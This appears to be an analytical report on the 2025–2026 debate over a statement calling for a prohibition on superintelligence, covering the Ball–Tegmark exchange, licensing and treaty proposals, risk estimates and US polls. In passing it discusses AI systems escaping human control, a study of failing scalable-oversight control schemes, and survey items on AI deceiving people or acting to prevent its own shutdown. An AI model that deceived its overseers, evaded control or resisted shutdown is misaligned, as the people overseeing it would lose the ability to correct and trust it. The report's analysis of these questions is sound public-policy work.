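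The statement's supporters replied that people can agree on a goal before they know how to reach it. According to Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, Alexander defended vague statements of intent because they let people see that others care, and somebody can then write a specific plan. Kokotajlo called the statement common sense and agreed that it was not a detailed policy. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners had demanded an end to child labour without first defining "child" or "labour".

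Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He has a point, since an inspector can check a child's age but nobody can measure whether a half-trained model will turn out to be superintelligent. That makes the goal harder to put into practice, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to agree on it first. Ball's better argument was that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". If every practical law would do more harm than good, agreement on the goal could be harmful too, because it would create pressure to pass one of them. Alexander asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing, and much of the later debate was about that.

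### Tegmark's licensing model

In the debate, Tegmark proposed avoiding the definition by having the United States regulate AI as it regulates medicines, through an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If credible experts thought a system could cause harm, the company would have to show that the system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons. If the system was very powerful, the company would also have to show that it could control it. Independent experts with no financial stake would then weigh the benefits against the harms.

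His main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He argued that a rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not have stopped the next drug from damaging babies' kidneys, whereas a clinical trial can reveal harms nobody thought to list. He wrongly said the drug had injured more than 100,000 American babies. Roughly 10,000 children were affected, most of them born in other countries. The correct history supports his argument better, because the FDA refused to approve the drug at the time and kept it off the American market by asking for more evidence.

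Ball replied that regulators rarely ask a company to prove a negative. Nobody can prove that an aeroplane will not crash, so aviation officials check positive claims about its parts, such as whether a turbine meets a technical standard. Tegmark answered that the government ultimately wants to know how many hours an aircraft flies between failures. He added that a company must calculate that the risk of meltdown is very low before it may start building a nuclear reactor. Engineers can calculate that risk because they understand how reactors fail, but no one has a comparable method for a machine much smarter than its examiners. Tegmark's agency would therefore probably have to reject every such system at first, which he would presumably accept.

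His claim that the law needs no definition is also doubtful, because the law would still have to specify which systems a company must submit. Ball gave an example from medicine, the company Lumina, which released genetically engineered bacteria meant to prevent tooth decay. He said Lumina did not have to consult the FDA because the statute treats the bacteria as probiotics.

Ball worried most about how politicians would use the agency. He argued that AI does so many things that its regulator would need very wide authority, which industries that felt threatened could use to block competitors. He said the outcome would not concern him if the Supreme Court voted in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law. But a panel that included union representatives might reject a useful model because it displaced workers. He predicted that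 many signatories had vaguer concerns than Tegmark's.

Tegmark agreed that the signatories had many different reasons for signing and described some he had heard from them. Mullen mainly feared losing control, which he saw as a threat to national security whether a foreign power or a superintelligence overthrew the government. Bannon feared that AI would make workers economically obsolete and dependent on handouts. These accounts are second-hand, but neither man gave a reason in FLI's press release. They also support Ball's prediction, since a regulator who shared Bannon's fear would have to judge models by their effect on jobs. In reply, Tegmark proposed starting with a single requirement that companies make a good quantitative case that a model will not overthrow the government.

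### How licensing differs from the statement

Tegmark treats the licensing model and the prohibition as versions of the same idea. In a LessWrong post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he wrote that the FDA's rules can be seen as a strict ban on releasing medicines that have not passed clinical trials and won approval from independent experts. Licensing and prohibition both make an activity illegal until someone meets a test, but the tests are different.

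| | The statement | Tegmark's licensing model |
|---|---|---|
| What is illegal by default | Developing superintelligence | Mainly releasing a powerful system that experts think could cause harm |
| Whom a developer has to convince | Scientists broadly | A panel of independent experts |
| What the public must do | Give strong buy-in | Nothing, once the law exists |

The first row matters most because a drug company may make and test a new compound before it has approval to sell it. Under the same rule, an AI company could build a superintelligence and test it in its own data centre. If Tegmark is right about the danger, a check before launch could then come too late. He was inconsistent about this, since his single requirement was for proof before launch, but elsewhere in the debate he wanted to make sure that no one could build superintelligence before people could control it. His nuclear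 example fits the statement better than his medical one, because a reactor's owner needs permission before construction starts.

The licensing model does not require public buy-in, so an agency could approve a superintelligence that most people did not want, which the statement would forbid. Unlike the statement, the model would also cover systems that are far short of superintelligence but might help a terrorist.

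So Tegmark was defending something different from what he had signed. Ball said in his closing statement that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the ban itself. He added that he would be open to asking companies for guarantees about tests of their models, depending on the details, and would not have reacted to such a proposal as he had to the statement. The two men came closer on policy than their opening speeches suggested, partly because Tegmark had changed the proposal.

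### Whether anyone could do the research

Ball objected to the safety condition by asking how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it, according to Marketing AI Institute's summary. In the debate, he argued that researchers could not settle the matter by speculation and would have to build at least large parts of such a system in a constrained setting. If so, a prohibition on development would forbid the experiments that might satisfy the condition for lifting it.

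Mowshowitz reports that another commentator, Simeon, replied that developers could prove a system safe before building it. Mowshowitz doubts that such a proof is possible and would accept a very low risk instead. Researchers can learn something from weaker systems, but a method for controlling a weak system may fail on one clever enough to find its flaws, so Ball is probably right that theory and small experiments will not be enough for everyone. A law could allow dangerous experiments under guard, but someone would have to decide who may run them.

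Ball also objected that an exception for research would give one specially approved group a monopoly, perhaps run by a cartel of governments, with nobody able to check its power. Asked for his worst fear, he described a society something like that of the Middle Ages. A few people would control AI as a tool of violence, a middle class would live off its legal privileges, and a large underclass would have little say over their own lives. He thought this outcome was very likely and that licensing made it more likely.

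Mowshowitz complained that Ball and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, offered only a choice between building superintelligence at the first opportunity and creating a global organisation with unchecked power. Simeon pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. A LessWrong commenter cited the biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another) in the 1970s without a law requiring it. But those biologists were a small profession with little money at stake, while AI companies have invested enormous sums.

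A stronger reply is that the statement does not require any research project. Governments could prohibit superintelligence and authorise nobody to build it. Progress towards lifting the ban would be slow, perhaps very slow, but there would be no monopoly. Ball's objection therefore applies much more to people like Bengio, who want to reach superintelligence eventually, than to those who never want it. Ball seemed to recognise this when he told Alexander that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build it, and that he objected to the part about waiting for proof of safety.

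He could also have compared the risk of a public monopoly with that of a private one. Without a prohibition, the first company to build a controllable superintelligence could have the same unchecked power, with even less claim to represent anyone. Tegmark said that critics on the left fear a huge concentration of power in a small group in San Francisco.

### Whether other countries would join

Even a good American law would leave other countries free to continue. Ball doubted that governments would cooperate, and said it would be very damaging for the United States to slow itself down while others did not. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that a ban in the West would give China a monopoly and that North Korea, Iran or criminal groups might develop superintelligence in secret. A LessWrong commenter who appears to work at OpenAI also thought a prohibition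 would drive companies and nations to hide their work, which would be terrible for safety.

Tegmark repeated the argument he had made to Beck, that China's leaders would not allow a company to build a machine that might overthrow them. This time he added that Musk had told him about warning senior Chinese officials, at a meeting in spring 2023, that a superintelligence built in China would run the country instead of the Communist Party. The officials looked unhappy, by Musk's account, and Tegmark said that within a month China had introduced its first AI regulations. The timing proves little, because China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022. But if Musk described the meeting accurately, the officials seem to have taken the warning seriously.

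Harris, the technology critic, offered better evidence when he signed. He pointed out that Xi Jinping had personally asked that his last meeting with Biden include an agreement to keep AI out of the two countries' nuclear command systems. This shows that the two governments can agree on a limit when both see the danger. But neither gave up much by keeping people in charge of its nuclear weapons. A government that believed it could control superintelligence would give up far more by agreeing not to build it.

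Both debaters treated China as less important than Washington usually does. Ball said it would be bad if China became the dominant technological power, but that his nightmare was tyranny. He argued that a ban depends on cooperation he did not expect, though he never claimed that a treaty was impossible. Tegmark's evidence about the attitudes of Chinese leaders did not change his view.

### How much risk each side expects

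Shapira, the podcast's host, thought these policy disagreements all depended on one number, the chance of a catastrophe, and asked both men for their estimates. Ball put the chance that AI would take over the world and kill large numbers of people at well below 1 percent, perhaps 0.01 percent. Tegmark thought people would lose control more than 90 percent of the time if companies could legally launch superintelligence with no regulator like the FDA to stop them. These are estimates of different events, since Tegmark assumed that companies would build superintelligence and counted any loss of control, but they are still very far apart.

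Tegmark based his estimate partly on a paper he wrote with students at MIT. They examined a well-known proposal for control, in which people supervise superintelligence with the help of other AI systems, and he said it failed 92 percent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. The result applies to one method and depends on the model's assumptions, and somebody may find a better one. He invited anyone who had a better method to publish it.

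Ball had several reasons for his low number. He believed that AI companies would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government, and would call the authorities instead. He thought that panels of experts tend to exaggerate risks because they imagine a society that does nothing to adapt to a new technology. He said that someone who saw today's AI tools five years earlier would have predicted ruined elections and no jobs for programmers. He also argued that technologies have always helped to improve themselves without a runaway explosion, as when people used iron to make better iron.

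Tegmark replied that thalidomide's makers would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. On runaway improvement, he said people had always been part of the loop and had slowed it down. Machines that did their own research might improve at a pace like that of a nuclear explosion, in which one splitting atom sets off two, then four, then eight, and nobody has time to intervene. Ball argues against the idea that superintelligence could do anything, but *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a response to one of his essays, argues that it would only have to be better than people to defeat humanity.

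Ball's examples were reassuring about ordinary AI, but they were weak evidence about a machine that does research without people, because no one had built one. Tegmark's confidence rested on a theory about such a machine rather than on examples, and neither man had a way to test the other's number.

Ball and Tegmark agreed that some risks are too big for the courts. Ball prefers to let companies release products and injured people sue. When Ball mentioned liability, Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded that lawsuits do not work for the worst disasters, where the damage exceeds what any company owns, and that government has a role there. But he wanted it to act on physical bottlenecks, such as firms that make DNA to order, and to let safety standards for AI models develop from experience over a decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether those standards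 might come after superintelligence, Ball said that they might.

For someone with Ball's estimate of the risk, that is a reasonable answer, but for Tegmark it concedes the whole argument. Shapira was right that the numbers explain a great deal, but they do not explain Ball's fear of tyranny. That fear has little to do with the chance of extinction, and someone who put the chance at 20 percent could share it.

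### Krishnan and the "Stop AI" charge

Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI policy, endorsed Ball's criticism on X and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. The White House appears not to have responded formally in 2025. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he announced he would leave at the end of the month but gave no reason.

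Krishnan's charge, taken literally, was wrong, because the signatories asked for a prohibition on one kind of system and FLI's release said that they did not want to slow AI development. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the charge is hard to reconcile with Krishnan's own forecast, since Krishnan does not expect even AGI any time soon. If that forecast is right, a reasonable ban would hardly affect current work for years, so Krishnan would lose little by agreeing to it.

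This reply is good but has two weaknesses. It assumes that regulators would share Krishnan's forecast. If they were more worried than he is, they might stop a model that he regards as harmless, and their mistake would harm his companies. The reply is also much weaker against Ball, who expected an extremely capable system within about five years and so had to worry about a definition that covered it.

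Krishnan might also have meant that such demands lead to "Stop AI". The commenter who appears to work at OpenAI made this argument more carefully, writing that nobody has defined what it means to develop superintelligence "as separate from developing AI in general". If the two are the same activity until quite late, a ban that begins early enough to be useful would stop much other work. Tegmark thinks they are separate paths and that governments can choose the one that leads to controllable tools. He told Ball that many people in Congress see only a choice between more AI and less.

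### Whether the prohibition could ever end

Some critics thought the two conditions were a polite way of asking for a permanent ban. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met them, listing fire, the printing press, the chemical industry, cars, television and mobile phones. The reader thought new technologies had always caused a moral panic, and expected the ban to last more or less forever, or until a secret military project or Chinese laboratory ignored it.

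A moral panic does not show that the public as a whole rejects something, since many people bought cars while others denounced them. But the list does reveal a problem. People usually come to accept a technology by using it or watching their neighbours use it. Nobody could do that with a superintelligence that governments had prohibited, so the public would have to consent in advance, on the word of experts, which is a harder test than the car had to pass.

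The condition that scientists agree on safety has better precedents. Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA, then agreed at a 1975 conference on precautions that would let most of it resume. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos parodied the statement by demanding a prohibition on supercolliders until scientists agreed that the machines would not create a black hole and swallow the universe. Physicists did study whether their colliders could create dangerous black holes, and concluded that the machines were safe. But they had a well-tested theory to work from, and researchers have nothing similar for superintelligence.

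Other people declined to sign because they would not support a permanent ban or thought one was impossible. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a LessWrong post that answers common reasons for refusing, advised them to ally with supporters of a permanent ban, even if they themselves thought it impossible. This is a sensible tactic, but it does not reassure critics who fear that those supporters would never agree to lift the ban.

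Ball objected for nearly the opposite reason. He disliked the conditions for lifting the ban more than he would have disliked a permanent ban. This surprised Kokotajlo, and Mowshowitz suspected that Ball was wrong about how he would have reacted. Without the conditions, FLI would have lost the signatories who want superintelligence one day. People who worry about a permanent ban would also have liked the text even less, so no wording could have satisfied both them and Ball.

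Another critic, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, objected to asking the public at all. The critic wrote on LessWrong that they would happily have signed the new statement if it had contained only the condition about scientists. Years of living with California's referendums had made them sceptical of direct democracy. They thought that people instinctively dislike free speech, immigration and free markets, and that societies have them because elites took a strong stand. The critic accepted that FLI did not ask for a referendum, but FLI did not rule one out.

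The comparison with free speech is weak in one respect, because nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way they can ignore a newspaper they dislike. Kokotajlo recalled that colleagues at OpenAI used to say they needed to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let the company build it. So at least some of his colleagues also thought they needed the public's permission, if only for practical reasons.

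### Hype and present harms

Several sceptics thought superintelligence was the wrong subject. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. On this view, banning superintelligence would be pointless, and the harm comes from what companies do in pursuit of it.

Noema's *The politics of superintelligence* (2025), published in December, makes a more political argument. In passages quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, the essay argues that researchers who write about AGI timelines and alignment lend "scholarly authority to speculative fiction" and reinforce the industry's story that its product is inevitable. It says this prophecy helps to fulfil itself, because money flows to AGI and leaves other approaches short of funds. The essay mentions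 existing alternatives, such as the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand, which are part of a movement to give communities collective control of their data.

Persuasion's *The misguided panic about superintelligence* warns that frightening stories may drown out a more sober public debate. The essay suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and seeing how much more plausible the claim becomes. It argues that advanced AI could help with many of the real threats to human survival. That may be true, but FLI would say that controllable tools could do the same work. The exercise would be a stronger objection to a ban on AI in general than to a ban on superintelligence.

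These essays are about superintelligence in general and do not discuss FLI's sentence in detail. Their argument is partly right about the statement. FLI wrote in the preamble that leading companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade, and a reader could take that as confirmation that they are close. Gebru and her colleagues had made a similar complaint about the pause letter.

The objection that the statement served the companies is harder to accept, since their chief executives refused to sign it. It is also unclear whether concern about superintelligence crowds out concern about existing products. Kim, a clergyman, defended state laws on children's safety and workers' rights in June 2025 and signed FLI's statement in October. But his example is weak evidence about voters or journalists, whose attention may be more limited.

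The sceptics also have to explain why prohibiting something impossible would do harm. Their best answer is that lawmakers have limited time, and debating an imaginary machine leaves them less of it for real ones. That harm would be moderate if the sceptics are right about the technology, but dismissing the subject could do much more harm if they are wrong.

### Critics who wanted more

Some supporters of a ban thought FLI had asked for too little. One signatory argued online that the prohibition should also cover AGI, because nobody can be sure that a project that produces AGI will stop there. A company with software as capable as one human worker could run it faster or make thousands of copies, and the result might outperform all humans without any new discovery. This route is more direct than the one Tegmark described, in which AGI first has to improve its own design. Another commenter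 replied that a statement against AGI would have attracted too little agreement to be useful yet.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, would have written a different statement but signed this one to avoid a quarrel over small differences. Others objected to Tegmark's comparison with the FDA. A LessWrong commenter argued that an American licensing office could do nothing about a data centre in another country, and that the right model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

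In November 2025 Aaron Scher and his colleagues at Soares's institute proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the two governments do not trust each other, inspectors would track specialised AI chips and check what their owners use them for. People could continue to use today's AI applications.

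The design answers the charge that supporters of a ban have no plan. It deals well with Ball's first objection, because officials can measure computation and would not have to decide whether a model counts as superintelligent. In principle, it also addresses his doubt about other countries. Scher and his colleagues admitted that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that better training methods could make the limits less effective.

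The treaty mostly confirms Ball's other fears. It would stop general progress in AI well before superintelligence, which is closer to Krishnan's "Stop AI" than to FLI's promise not to slow development. It would also ban some research and give inspectors considerable power over chips and laboratories. Signing FLI's statement does not commit anyone to this treaty, and many signatories might reject it. Ball had predicted that a practical version of the statement would be unpleasant to sign, and this one probably would be for some signatories.

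### The company the signatories kept

Few people seem to have objected publicly to signing beside Bannon or the Sussexes in the last months of 2025, and no prominent signatory is known to have withdrawn because of another name on the list. This may not mean much, since anyone unwilling to appear next to Bannon could decline to sign without being asked why.

The campaign's tone also drew complaints. One signatory wrote on LessWrong that an announcement email sent after the release included the line "Let's take our future back from Big Tech". The signatory disliked this kind of populism and feared it would put off undecided employees of large technology companies.

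Tegmark's own post drew similar criticism. He divided the AI safety community into a camp that wants to race to superintelligence safely and a camp that does not want to race at all, and he invited readers to choose. Several commenters thought this would harden the division. One was annoyed that Tegmark had overlooked a third position, which is to try for global coordination, prepare for its failure by investing in safety, and not expect a relatively responsible company to stop on its own. Another defended the division, arguing that one camp's plan would kill everyone and that people should not hide this to be polite. An AI company employee who held the third position could have agreed with most of FLI's sentence and still felt that the campaign was aimed at people like them.

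## What polls from October 2025 to 2026 say about public support

The statement would keep its prohibition in place until superintelligence has "strong public buy-in". FLI published a poll on the subject on 19 October 2025, three days before it released the statement. Pollsters have since asked Americans about AI many times, but few have asked about superintelligence. The polls below cover only the United States, so they don't show what people in China or Europe would accept.

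### FLI's poll

The polling firm Bryson Gillette carried out the survey online between 29 September and 5 October, reaching 2,000 American adults by text message and through a survey panel (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" pursues complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition is almost the same as the one in the statement's preamble. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits from superhuman AI, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks.

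They then rated reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. Sixty-seven percent thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66 percent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. The firm's report presents these ratings before the respondents' overall positions. If the questionnaire followed the same order, having just thought about extinction may have made people warier, though they had also just thought about an end to disease and scarcity.

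Bryson Gillette sorted people by how they thought the technology should be developed. "Not bought in" meant they wanted it never developed, or developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. "Bought in" meant they wanted it developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. On superhuman AI, 64 percent were not bought in, 16 percent were bought in and 16 percent were ambiguous.

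The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 64 percent in two ways. In the highlights, FLI wrote that these people want proof of safety or no superhuman AI at all, and further down that they want "scientific agreement" on safety, which is closer to the statement's condition. The first description is safer because the pollster's summary mentions confirmation but not who would confirm it.

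The firm's report does not break the 64 percent down by party, but it describes this group as ideologically similar to adults overall, the small bought-in group as leaning Republican, and the ambiguous group as leaning Democratic. Democrats and Republicans both supported "heavily regulated development" more than any other approach. Democrats' second choice was to regulate AI like medicines, while Republicans' was to regulate it like software.

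### If someone showed that it was safe

The 64 percent combines two opinions. Thirty percent of the American respondents thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, which leaves 34 percent who would accept it once it was shown to be safe. The signatories are divided in the same way.

If scientists proved a superhuman AI safe and everyone believed them, the 34 percent would join the 16 percent already in favour, bringing support to 50 percent. The 30 percent would still be opposed, and the rest would be ambiguous or unsure. There would no longer be a majority against development, but the statement's prohibition could well still apply, because its second condition is "strong" public buy-in, and half the public hardly meets that. For expert-level AI, the same calculation gives 57 percent in favour and 17 percent opposed.

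Not everyone would believe the scientists, since one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. If the same proportion of the 34 percent rejected the proof, support for superhuman AI would reach only about 43 percent. A proof of safety also might not answer some objections. Sixty-five percent thought the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and a perfectly controllable machine could make that problem worse.

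Opinions may change, which this calculation doesn't account for. People who say "never" to a hypothetical machine might accept one that could cure their illness, and people who say "only if safe" might find a new reason to refuse.

### Tegmark's 95 percent

Tegmark has claimed that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He counted all respondents as opposed except the 5 percent who wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible", which the Future of Life Institute called support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development".

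The 95 percent figure is too high. On superhuman AI, it includes the 64 percent who did not support it, but also 16 percent who gave ambiguous answers and about 11 percent who would let companies proceed through normal business processes. The remaining 4 percent or so gave none of these answers. Competition is a normal business process, so some of the 11 percent may be content with a race.

The answers to another question in the survey also conflict with the claim. Bryson Gillette asked separately about support for "unrestricted development", and 39 percent of people who scored low on a test about what AI can do supported it. Low scorers made up 15 percent of the sample, so the supporters among them were almost 6 percent of all respondents, before counting supporters with higher scores.

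Tegmark could defensibly say that only about one American in twenty wants superhuman AI as fast as possible, and that nearly two-thirds oppose building it under current conditions. That is still a poor result for the companies. The level of opposition is close to that in 2023, when Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63 percent of voters thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The two questions differ too much to show that opinion did not change, but the earlier result suggests that this opposition existed well before the statement.

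### A ban, regulation or nothing

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that works on AI risks, asked voters to choose between policies. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through online panels that people join by choice, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of three options:

- A ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than those that already exist. Companies could build such systems only after further research had proved them safe.
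- Guardrails would oblige companies to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- With no regulation, the makers of AI would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal acts.

Voters chose between two options at a time. They preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, guardrails to a ban by 66 to 21, and a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. Support for a ban was therefore 42 points higher when the alternative was no regulation than when it was guardrails.

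The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63 percent as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. A second test in the survey supports this. Asked to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with guardrails, 38 percent chose the identically worded ban.

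The 66 to 21 result is evidence against public support for stopping AI development now, but weaker evidence against support for FLI's statement. The ban in the question would stop even an ordinary chatbot if it was more powerful than today's, while the statement would prohibit only superintelligence. The question's description of guardrails also assumes that they can keep AI under human control. A voter who believed that had little reason to want a ban, but many signatories think nobody knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence.

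The institute wrote that it had paired most policy options with their strongest objection. But these three questions describe the options without any objections, so they do not show how voters would choose after hearing that a ban might help China or that guardrails might fail.

In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, and 8 percent disagreed. This proposal is much closer to the statement. But respondents only had to agree or disagree, and the question mentioned no drawbacks. Many who agreed may have seen it as a safety rule rather than a ban.

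By September 2026, two members of Congress had proposed a law that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent of likely voters supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it, in a survey of more than 1,300 by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The result is striking because a permanent ban goes further than FLI's statement. But voters could only support or oppose the whole package, so the poll does not show which half they liked or whether they would have preferred guardrails.

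Later that month, CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but that very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to do while slowing down. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In that poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. These two surveys were about AI in general, and people who oppose stopping all AI development might still support stopping superintelligence.

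### How much the wording matters

In October 2025, while FLI was preparing its launch, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.5 percent agreed at least somewhat that it is wrong to create AI whatever its benefits. The researchers had described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendation apps. Yet in FLI's poll, taken days earlier, only 17 percent wanted a permanent ban on expert-level AI, a far more alarming technology. The most likely explanation is the question format, since it is easier to agree somewhat with a strong statement than to pick "never" when "only after it is shown to be safe" is also available.

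Questions about extinction vary even more. Yahoo and YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, just after the statement appeared. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports that 53 percent of them thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity. A year later, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about the risks of AI's growth, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The lower figure doesn't show that Americans had calmed down, because a person can think something "somewhat likely" without calling it a "high risk". The 2026 poll also asked about extinction alongside hacking and job losses, which may have seemed far more probable.

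Wording also affects whether Americans seem willing to cooperate with other countries, which a ban would probably require. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. They split 51 to 49, and six in ten Republicans preferred acting alone. A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, and Republicans supported it 49 percent to 33. The second question described a concrete form of cooperation and compared it to aviation safety, which may have made it sound less like giving up sovereignty.

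Majorities can still support regulating AI after respondents hear an argument against it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) reported that majorities in both parties favoured five proposals for regulating AI, even though respondents found some merit in the argument that regulation could harm innovation.

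### What respondents know

Many respondents are judging a technology they say they know little about. Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March 2026 for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that poll, 53 percent said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, and 46 percent said they did not know enough to answer whether the people leading AI development represented their interests.

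The Yahoo poll suggests that people often haven't thought through their opinions on advanced AI. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people could no longer control it, so at least 24 percent must have given both answers. They might believe that people could lose control of a less intelligent machine, but more likely they judged each statement separately.

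FLI's poll tested respondents' knowledge of 16 possible abilities of AI. Of those with high scores, 72 percent did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of those with low scores. But the test included questions about whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who had followed the warnings about AI would know the answers, so the test partly measured exposure to those warnings. Low scorers may also include people who clicked through the survey without reading it, which would help explain why so many supported unrestricted development.

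The polls give mixed evidence on how self-described knowledge of AI relates to opinions about it. In FLI's poll, people who called themselves experts were more open to AI development. Quinnipiac found that half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Neither poll shows whether or how learning more would affect an ordinary person's opinion.

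### The sponsors

The three poll results closest to the statement come from FLI, the AI Policy Institute and Data for Progress, all of which have a political aim. FLI was about to launch a campaign for a prohibition. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the AI Policy Institute's mission as educating people about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI because of the catastrophic risks of superintelligence. Beall, who signed the statement, works at the institute's sister organisation, the AI Policy Network.

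Sponsorship does not make the numbers false, since a sponsor has more influence over the questions and the headline than over the count. FLI published results that do not help its case, such as the majorities who saw good reasons to develop superhuman AI, and it invited independent researchers to run similar polls. The AI Policy Institute published its full wording, including the question in which a ban lost badly, though that result suits a group whose main demand is oversight.

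The age pattern in the institute's survey is a reason to doubt its sample. Concern about AI rose with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and over, while the Wisconsin, AP-NORC and ABC polls found younger adults more negative than older ones and Quinnipiac found little difference. The institute says that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. That is reassuring about the panel at that time, but it doesn't show that the questions were fair. The institute's large margins, such as 66 to 21, are probably reliable, but its exact percentages are less so, especially for young voters.

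### Republicans and Democrats

Party differences depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac found that 88 percent of Democrats but only 59 percent of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The same month, Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that slightly more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating it. Much of the reversal is probably because Quinnipiac asked people to judge the government, which Trump led, and Vanderbilt apparently did not.

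| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | 84% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 72% | 63% | Common Dreams |
| Ban more powerful AI, if the alternative is no regulation | 73% | 56% | AI Policy Institute |
| Ban more powerful AI, if the alternative is guardrails | 26% | 18% | AI Policy Institute |
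| Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% | Axios |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | Quinnipiac University |
| AI is risky for society (top two of five answers) | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues |
| AI's growth brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

Much like the signatories, majorities of voters in both parties want AI kept under human control, for partly different reasons. The Los Angeles Times reports that Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment. But only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats, and Republicans are more reluctant to coordinate with other countries. Bannon and Beck are therefore more worried about AI than many of the voters they speak to.

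Democrats and Republicans agree more firmly on regulation than on a ban. When the AI Policy Institute offered both options, Democrats preferred guardrails to a ban by 64 percent to 26, and Republicans by 69 to 18. Neither party is united on how to regulate. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to a race with China, but they split almost evenly on whether the technology industry, state governments or Congress should oversee it.

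Many voters may not see a ban and regulation as alternatives. In FLI's poll, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least 37 percent supported both. Someone who wants superintelligence only after it is shown to be safe might see little difference between a temporary prohibition and a strict licensing law. Pollsters could test this by presenting voters with the statement's prohibition and a law like the one Tegmark proposed to Ball side by side, with the best objection to each.

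## From a list of names to a joint programme, January to September 2026

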